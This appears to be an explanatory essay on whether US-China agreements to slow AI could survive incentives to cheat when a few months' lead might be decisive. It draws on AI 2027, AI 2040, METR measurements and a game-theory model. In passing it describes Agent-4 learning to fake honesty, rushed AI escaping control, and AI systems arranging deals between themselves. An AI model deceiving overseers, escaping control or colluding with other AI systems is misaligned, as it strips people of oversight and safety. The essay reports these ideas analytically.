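# Breakout Incentives and the Stability of AI Agreements When a Small Lead Could Be Decisive

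## Can an agreement hold when a small lead could win everything?

In arms control, breakout means abandoning an agreement's limits, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage before the other parties can respond. The problem takes an unusual form in proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), because some forecasters think a state whose AI was a few months ahead of its rivals could turn that lead into overwhelming power. Some of these forecasters have also written detailed scenarios in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and keep to the agreement for years.

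An agreement may seem unlikely to hold if a short lead wins everything, because each government has a strong reason to cheat. Each also has a strong reason to fear that the other is cheating, which gives it a further reason to cheat first.

Under an agreement on fishing quotas, a country that catches twice its quota makes a little extra money, but the other countries find out from port records and punish it with tariffs the next season. If one season of overfishing let a country seize every other fleet for good, the others could not punish it afterwards, and a sensible government would worry about its neighbours' boats even if it did not want to seize them. A scenario in which a lead in AI would be decisive and an agreement still lasts therefore needs some explanation of why nobody breaks out.

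The problem is plainest in two scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues forecast that AI companies will automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within about three years. The scenario has a "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which some humans keep control. In both, the US and Chinese AI systems eventually arrange a deal.

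The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 and recommends a course of action. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to limit AI and inspect each other's data centres, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The terms of the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, treats that phrase as the core of the definition. In the debate about agreements, the term means a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder, usually a state, to dominate all rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies it to a country racing for superintelligence and leaves open whether that country would dominate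 through force, economic weight or mass persuasion.

A decisive advantage is hard to gain. Members of Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed whether the United States had one in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and continuing to build bombs. Another doubted it because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. So even a monopoly on atomic bombs may not have been enough. A decisive advantage is even harder to gain today because several states have nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

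Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses almost the same definition. People usually expect that such a system would design weapons, break into computer networks and plan military campaigns better than any human staff could, even if it is not itself a weapon.

A lead of months seems important only because of the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. In ordinary times, a company two months behind its competitor is hardly behind. But at one point in the scenario *AI 2027*, AI researchers at the leading American company make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while the Chinese project trails by two months. If that pace lasted, two months would hold more than eight years of progress at the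 old rate, though Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns to set in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, like Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could ..." (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and not everyone accepts the conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will improve smoothly enough for no single step to confer such an advantage.

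*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Agent-4, the most advanced system in *AI 2027* when the story splits, is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so it learned to look honest. Misalignment complicates the puzzle because a government that rushes to superintelligence could win the race and still cause a disaster by losing control of the system.

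*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (*H100e*), the compute of a single H100, which is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A newer chip that does three times the work counts as three H100e. The fictional leading company in *AI 2027* has 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, on campuses that draw two gigawatts of electricity. Computing on that scale is difficult to hide, which is a large part of why both scenarios build their agreements around chips.

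*Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. For AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues list spies and satellites, inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing, and perhaps one day reliable lie detectors. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks workable approaches exist but expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons.

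Any measure that relies on counting chips works only if dangerous AI needs many of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* imagined that both governments had obtained an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence. Each could then run it without the other's knowledge, and the commenter asked what would keep the deal stable.

### Why signing is easier than complying

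In the scenario *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder in August 2027 whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The Chinese leadership, which is behind in AI, concludes that small differences in AI today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a mutual slowdown that December, and their engineers think the technical means of enforcement would work. But neither government trusts those means to guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do nothing.

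*AI 2040* has the two governments reach an agreement. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, says China would sign because its leaders share the American worries about speed, social disruption and human extinction. He adds that they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

That is a good reason to sign an agreement but a weaker reason to comply with it. A government that prefers a tie to a loss may well prefer a secret win to a tie, and the more it believes a small lead would be decisive, the more it should want a secret win. The risk of misalignment reduces this incentive, because leaders who expect a hurried superintelligence to turn on them have less to gain from building one in secret. How much less depends on their beliefs about their own engineers, which the other side can't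 inspect.

Fear, like ambition, can lead a government to break an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the reasoning of those who want America to race. They argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, it would be intolerable for an adversary to get it first. A government that thinks this way could break the agreement on a reasonable suspicion that its rival is cheating. Some suspicion will always be reasonable, because no inspector can prove that a country contains no hidden computers.

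For this reason, Alexander says the agreement has to be "trustless", meaning that each party does better with the agreement than without it, even while expecting the other to cheat as much as possible. The difficult question is whether any real agreement could meet that description.

### Three ways to break an agreement

So far, "cheating" has covered three ways a party can leave an agreement. It can hide what it does, act openly and fast, or gradually stop complying over months or years. Each needs a different defence, and an agreement that is safe against one may be vulnerable to another.

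A *covert project* is AI development that a party to an agreement hides from the other parties. Suppose a government declares all its large data centres but hides 30,000 chips that a now-bankrupt company bought before the agreement. It installs them in a disused mine with its own power supply and moves two hundred engineers there. Inspectors find nothing wrong at the declared sites while the research continues in the mine.

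The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The AI Futures Project assumes that something similar would happen under its own plan. According to Alexander, it estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and assumes that each side would hide the remaining 1.5% and use them for the most dangerous purpose available. A hidden project would have to stay hidden long enough to matter, with a small fraction of the chips that the open projects have.

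In a *sudden open breakout*, a party breaks the agreement without trying to hide it. Suppose an agreement caps the compute that any developer may use to train a model. A government expels the foreign inspectors, posts soldiers at its data centres and uses every chip in them for AI research. It is betting that it can reach superintelligence before the other side decides how to respond.

In this case, everyone knows about the breakout almost immediately. The outcome depends on how far the government can get before a response takes effect, and on what the response is. The other side might start racing too, or it might attack the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would meet any aggressive bid for dominance in AI with sabotage, much as nuclear powers deter one another. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) warns that chips accumulated during a slowdown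 could make the race after a breakdown much faster than the one the agreement interrupted.

*Staged withdrawal* means leaving an agreement step by step. Suppose a newly elected government thinks the limits favour its rival. In spring its largest laboratory trains a model slightly over the cap and blames a measurement error. In summer the government refuses inspectors entry to one site, citing military secrets. In winter it gives the six months' notice that the treaty allows. None of these steps would obviously lead the other side to start a war, and when the notice period ends, the government is free of the limits and has a modest head start.

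This route may be the least dramatic, but Alexander considers the deal's decay the biggest risk of going too slowly under *AI 2040*'s plan. He has in mind precedents such as New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

A government could combine covert violation, open breakout and formal withdrawal. A covert project might prepare the algorithms for an open breakout, and the notice period before withdrawal would be a convenient time to move chips.

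### What a scenario can show

*AI 2027* is a forecast. It was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it states that it does not endorse many of its characters' choices in either ending. The failure of its governments to reach a deal in December 2027 is a guess about how governments behave. *AI 2040* is a recommendation. Alexander acknowledges that America is wise and far-sighted in it because the story requires it, while every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when it has a reason to.

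So an objection can be fatal to one kind of scenario and nearly harmless to the other. The claim that no American president would ever propose such a deal is a strong objection to a forecast that includes one. It is a weaker objection to a recommendation, since people recommend things that governments are not yet inclined to do, though a plan with no chance of adoption is of little use. The claim that China would sign and then successfully cheat, however, challenges *AI 2040* on a point where it is supposed to be strong.

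Both kinds can show whether a set of assumptions fits together. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes its own five scenarios as "internally coherent", which is about the right standard. Writing a story out in detail forces the writer to carry assumptions from one chapter into the next. If a six-month lead is decisive in chapter three, but in chapter eight a government suspects its rival of a secret project and does nothing, the story needs an explanation. Perhaps the hidden project is too slow to gain six months. The government may expect to find it in time, or to deter its use with a threat. Or the leaders may fear the technology more than they fear each other. A coherent scenario has to supply an explanation of this kind, and readers can then judge whether it is believable.

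A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. Detail makes a story more convincing but, if anything, less probable, because every added step also has to happen. A plot with ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the pace of AI progress in their scenario's 2027 roughly a median guess, and think actual progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the newer plan. Estimating whether they will adopt it, or whether the parties would then keep the deal, requires evidence from outside the scenario.

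## How large a lead would give overwhelming power

The claim that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive depends on four steps. First, AI takes over much of the work of AI research. Second, this speeds up research. Third, the leader pulls further ahead of its rival because it automated first. Fourth, the leader uses its better AI to gain military or economic dominance before the rival can catch up or hit back. If any step fails, the leader still has an advantage, but it isn't decisive.

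In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the time separating the leader from the runner-up. If the transition takes days and the runner-up trails by months, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition happened at an intermediate speed. The AI Futures Project's current forecasts fall in that middle range, so the outcome depends heavily on the details of each step.

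### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on automation comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at the American AI company Anthropic, studying internal performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent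 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger change in how researchers work, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through better algorithms and through more compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn need researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

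speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff estimate their gain at about 12 times.

AI already does a lot, but each further gain in speed requires much more labour than the last. A company can supply that labour by running more copies of its AI, though both the copies and the experiments need chips.

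Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop in which better AI does more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better AI. An intelligence explosion requires this loop to accelerate even with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings show that better AI adds much more labour than he had believed. He has changed his view less on whether labour can substitute for compute. A doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but experiments could still become the limit later. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in very large training runs, which extra researchers cannot replace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

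The doubling may also be a one-off gain rather than the start of a feedback loop. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it made the same jump a year later. METR's 80% figure contradicts this explanation, but METR's reasons for that figure are redacted.

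### Forecasts and measurements from November 2026

The AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimate and sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated on 10 November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as July, Kokotajlo had told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median date for full automation of AI research was the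 end of 2028.

The forecasts use several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for when AI will automate research. That range is fairly narrow, but most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement adds less confidence than it would if they were independent. The forecasts also don't estimate how far ahead the leader will be by then, or what it could do with its lead.

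Another sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, analysed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

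This does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break in trend. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep fall may also be partly catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of compute all at once. If so, the steep fall may not last once the backlog is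 used up.

### What six months is worth

Suppose country A leads country B by six months and both follow the same path. A automates its research and speeds up. B reaches the same point six months later, after A has spent half a year at the new speed. A's lead at that point, measured in progress at the old rate, is six months multiplied by the speed-up.

| Research speed-up | Progress in six months, at the old rate | Labour required in Cotra's simple model |
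|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 year | 4x |
| 10x | 5 years | 100x |
| 40x | 20 years | 1,600x |

The labour column comes from applying her formula to the algorithms alone, with experiment compute fixed and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The middle column assumes that A runs at full speed for all six months and that B learns nothing from A.

At 2x, close to what METR measured at Anthropic, A is a year ahead. That lead is valuable, but companies in many industries survive being a year behind. At 40x, A is twenty years ahead. A 1945 air force with propeller bombers would have had little hope against the supersonic jets and guided missiles of 1965. People who think a short lead could be decisive expect something close to the bottom row, though the evidence so far comes from the top row.

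But B is still only six months behind on the calendar. Unless A stops it, B will match A's current AI in about six months, so A has only that long to use its current advantage, however many years of progress the advantage represents. By then A will have an even better AI if progress is still fast, but B will nearly have caught up if progress has begun to level off.

### How far behind China is, and why it might not fall further

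*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts China about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, with about 12% of the world's AI compute. Estimates made in 2026 are both higher and lower. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. Mozilla estimated that Chinese models that anyone can download were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

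The size of the gap also depends on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, performed comparably to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). But it scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in tests by the American and British governments, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days on one index but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Military planners would probably care more about the cyberattack score than about a broad average.

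These comparisons cover public models, and companies often have stronger unreleased ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for months.

The current gap may matter less for an agreement than how much of China's progress depends on America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China builds with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress.

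If so, a leader that speeds up will tend to speed up its rival too. The leader could end distillation by keeping its best model secret, but spies are harder to stop. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. But the theft would not give China the company's data centres. A thief with far fewer chips can run fewer copies of the stolen AI and fewer experiments, so it falls behind again, though more slowly than if it had stolen nothing.

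### From better AI to better weapons

Suppose A gets its twenty years of progress. It now has extraordinary software for designing weapons, but its weapons are the same ones it had in the spring. In the first week, its AI designs an interceptor drone far better than anything in service. Engineers still have to build and fly prototypes, fix what breaks, set up a production line and make fifty thousand drones. If this takes two years, B will have had equally good AI for eighteen months by the time the drones are ready, and may have its own drones or a way to shoot down A's.

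AI would shorten those two years, perhaps by a lot. But research that needs ships, test ranges and furnaces would not speed up as much as AI research. The country with the better AI may also have worse factories. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists goods in which China leads the United States, including mid-range drones, industrial robots, machine tools, batteries, transformers and power plants. If the United States led in design, it would still have to build those designs with a smaller industrial base.

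Militaries can be slow to adopt even technology they already own. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. The interviewees often called adoption the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

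Three NATO countries and Russia rely on nuclear-armed submarines that nobody can find, and an attacker that finds all but one of them still faces the missiles on the last. Pruet and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could make these submarines findable. In their example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so that by 2040 the science has advanced by a century. When the last of twelve planned American submarines entered service, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what was expected at the end of that submarine's working life. But this takes a decade. Six months at the same rate would bring five years of progress in sensing, and someone would still have to build the sensors and place them across the oceans.

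A short lead looks more dangerous where the product is software. Exploiting a flaw in an enemy's command network requires no factory, so an AI that finds thousands of such flaws could be useful the same day. Pruet and colleagues add planning as another area where a short lead could matter. In some operations, a move looks good until one thinks several steps ahead, and a side whose AI plans further ahead can set traps that the other side cannot avoid. They also observe that the abilities of leading models have tended to improve together. The side that is first to gain one of these abilities will probably be first to gain many, and could use them in combination.

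People disagree about how much power intelligence alone could give a country. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like himself, who do not. Mowshowitz thinks sufficiently advanced AI could, for practical purposes, do everything its believers expect, but admits he has found no argument that persuades people like Lee.

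Much of their disagreement seems to be about what limits a state's power. A large enough lead in AI quickly removes limits on thinking, which are mostly what hold back hacking and planning. AI helps more slowly with fleets and missile defences, which take steel, practice and time. A six-month lead at today's pace of AI progress therefore looks far from decisive. At 40 times that pace it might be decisive, but probably only if the leader could use software to disable its rival's nuclear forces, or could keep the rival from catching up until the leader's factories had produced the weapons it needed. A lead of several years at that faster pace would be much harder to resist.

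### What governments believe about a lead

A government decides whether to cheat based on what it believes about a lead, and its beliefs may be wrong. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's AI. If it fears the rival is about to gain a sudden advantage, preventive war becomes more attractive, even if the fear is mistaken.

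Governments could easily misjudge the size of a lead. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Impressions of the gap with China can also change within a week. On 20 July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap within "weeks". Four days later, news came that it had done poorly in the government cyber tests. Foreign intelligence services may know more than the newspapers, but the most informative evidence about Anthropic's speed-up is secret, and a government that has to guess the size of the speed-up could overestimate or underestimate it.

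The critique of *AI 2040* argues that China probably would not see the danger even if it were real. China is a rising and confident power, and a few years of American progress might not convince its leaders that they need one of the most invasive deals in history. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

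The same disbelief would make China less likely to cheat, because a government that doesn't think a six-month lead is worth much has little reason to hide chips in a mine.

Beliefs can also change after an agreement is signed. Leaders who signed when AI doubled the speed of research might hear from their own scientists years later that a small hidden team could speed it up 40-fold. The scientists might be wrong, or exaggerating to get a bigger budget, but the leaders could still approve the project. If the other side discovered it, they would have no reliable way to tell that it would fail.

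## What game theory says about cheating for a decisive prize

Leaders who approve a secret AI project are taking a gamble. If the project succeeds before anyone stops it, their country may come to dominate its rivals, or the rushed AI may escape their control. If the other side discovers the project in time, it can respond against them. If they reject the project, they keep whatever the agreement gives them.

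A simple model puts these outcomes on one scale. A government cheats if

s[(1−m)W + mX] + (1−s)P > C

The left side is the average value of cheating and the right side is the value of complying. The letters stand for:

- s: the chance that the project wins before the other side stops it
- m: the chance that the rushed AI escapes control
- W: the value of winning with the AI under control
- X: the value of a catastrophe in which the AI escapes
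- P: the value of getting caught
- C: the value of complying

Solving for s gives the chance of success above which cheating pays:

s* = (C − P) / ((1−m)W + mX − P)

The top of the fraction is how much worse off the government is if it gets caught cheating than if it complies. The bottom is how much better success is than getting caught, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If the bottom is zero or negative, the formula no longer applies and cheating is never better than complying, because even success would be no better than getting caught. Cheating is also never better than complying if s* is 1 or more.

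Suppose complying is worth 50, getting caught 30, winning 100 and catastrophe 0, and a successful project has a one in five chance that its AI escapes and causes catastrophe. Success is then worth 80 on average, and s*, the chance of success above which cheating is the better choice, is (50 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.4. A government complies if it thinks a secret project has a 30% chance of success, and cheats if it thinks the chance is 50%.

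The numbers are arbitrary, but the way the threshold moves when one of them changes is informative.

| Case | What changes | s* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Nothing | 0.4 |
| Decisive prize | W = 1,000 | 0.026 |
| More dangerous AI | m = 0.5 | 1 (cheating never pays) |
| Suspicion of the rival | A 0.2 chance that the rival wins first, leaving 0, so C = 40 | 0.2 |
| Decisive prize and more dangerous AI | W = 1,000, m = 0.5 | 0.043 |
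| The same, with a much worse catastrophe | W = 1,000, m = 0.5, X = −1,000 | None (cheating never pays) |

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the government decides once, cheats fully or not at all, and cares only about the average outcome. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker with settled estimates of s and m, though for a real hidden project both would be guesses. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, built a more elaborate model of a moratorium on superintelligence and list similar gaps in their own. One is domestic politics. A president facing an election may want things that the country as a whole does not.

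### A prize too large to punish

Raising W from 100 to 1,000 cuts the threshold from 40% to 2.6%. A project that would almost certainly fail is now worth trying.

Harsher punishment helps little when the prize is large. If the other side's response makes getting caught worth 0 instead of 30, the threshold in the starting case rises from 40% to about 63%. With the larger prize, it rises only from 2.6% to about 6%. Getting it back to 40% would require making getting caught worth −450, which probably means a lost war. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could also help by wrecking the project, which would lower s. But the other side would have to find the project and be willing to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that such threats keep the situation stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects.

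*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. They are in the same position as a country that could seize every fishing fleet in one season, because a dead rival cannot punish them afterwards.

The gunslingers have a *commitment problem*, in which a mutually beneficial bargain fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Fearon works out when a first-strike advantage creates the same problem between states. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if B does. After the cost of war, A expects 60 from attacking first and B expects 50, so neither will settle for less. Those demands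 total 110, so no division of the territory satisfies both, though both would prefer many divisions to a war that they started at the same moment.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars against rising powers, in pre-emptive attacks, and in fights over assets that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power is about to happen. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his point about pre-emption, a state must either strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent.

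The size of the shift matters because a state can pay only a limited amount in advance. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year for ten years. B would have an even chance of winning a war this year but only a one in ten chance next year. War would cost each side 100, and the winner would take all the income. If B fights now, it can expect 400. A could instead offer B all of this year's income and half of each later year's, for a total of 550. But once A is stronger, nothing stops it from cutting B's share to a tenth, which would leave B with a total of 190. So B fights, even though both would be better off if A could commit to its offer.

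A country close to superintelligence would be in A's position. It could promise to share the benefits and leave other governments alone, but after winning it would have little reason to keep that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this period and identifies commitment problems as the main reason a pre-emptive war might break out. An agreement that slows AI progress on both sides can help, because power then shifts slowly enough for the other side to respond.

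Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not think peace was impossible, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks these advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

He also doubts that AI would create such an advantage between nuclear powers. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even AI at or beyond human level across a wide range of tasks would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect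 its systems from networks. If he is right, a state that was attacked first could still retaliate, and W is much closer to 100 than to 1,000. But a government that wrongly put W at 1,000 would still be tempted to cheat. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that belief and reality can differ.

### When the AI might escape

Raising m to 0.5 in the starting case makes success worth 50, the same as complying, so even a project certain to succeed would gain nothing by cheating. This is the hopeful result for anyone who wants fear of misalignment to sustain an agreement.

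But it depends on the prize being small. With W at 1,000 and even odds that the AI escapes, success is still worth 500 on average and the threshold is only about 4%. For the deal to be safe, leaders must also see catastrophe as very bad. With X at −1,000, success is worth 0 on average, which is worse than getting caught, so cheating is never worthwhile.

Cheating stops paying at any chance of success once

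m(C − X) ≥ (1−m)(W − C)

The government's loss in a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe, must be at least as large as its gain from winning, multiplied by the chance of winning. In the example, winning is 950 better than complying. At even odds, catastrophe must therefore be at least 950 worse than complying, so X can be no higher than −900. If the chance of catastrophe is only one in five, the loss must be at least four times the gain, so X can be no higher than −3,750.

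A government that cares above all about its own survival may treat conquest and extinction as about equally bad, since it ends either way, even though extinction is far worse for humanity. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this possibility in its model of an AI race. A team scores 1 for building AI safely and 0 for a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team scores 1 minus its enmity towards that team, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The starting case here also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, because both X and defeat by the rival are worth 0.

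In their model, teams also choose how many precautions to take. Taking fewer makes a team faster, and the fastest team wins. When two teams are at full enmity, neither knows its own skill or its rival's, and skill varies as much as precautions do, each team takes only half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the danger, because winning is no longer worth the extra risk.

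A secret project faces the same choice. Suppose the starting values hold and a careful version of the project has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing control. That version is worth 45, less than complying. If the engineers skip most of the safety tests, the chance of winning rises to 70% and the chance of losing control to 40%. This version is worth 51, more than complying, so the government would approve the project only in its more dangerous form. The actual m could therefore be higher than the leaders would prefer and still not deter them.

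### Fear of the other side's project

If a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat and win first, leaving the government with 0, complying is worth 40 instead of 50, and the threshold falls from 40% to 20%. With the other starting values unchanged, each percentage point of this risk lowers the threshold by one percentage point.

Suppose two governments each believe that a secret project of their own would have a 30% chance of success. Each complies as long as it trusts the other. Then a defector's story or an odd satellite photograph persuades each that the other is more than one-third likely to have a project under way. Each now puts the chance that its rival wins above 10%, which lowers the threshold for cheating below 30%, so both cheat. Neither would have cheated without these suspicions, which the cheating has now made true.

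In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the military version of this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side fears an attack partly because it knows that the other fears one. Fearon cites the idea, but if neither state wants to attack unless the other does, he thinks it farfetched that they would fail to solve the problem by talking. He also notes Powell's 1989 argument that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. Talking works less well for AI agreements if a government that intends to cheat would give the same assurances as an honest one.

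The spiral also occurs only if cheating can protect a country from its rival's project, either by finishing first or by helping to stop it. If the rival's project were equally likely to win whatever the government did, that risk would lower the value of complying, winning and getting caught in the same proportion, and the threshold would stay at 40%. A suspicious government might do better to demand an inspection or sabotage the rival's site.

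*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives an example in which fear alone is enough to make a country race. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. The United States goes ahead because that is the smaller risk.

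Even so, Katzke and Futerman think the race is usually a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) also disputes that racing is always the better choice.

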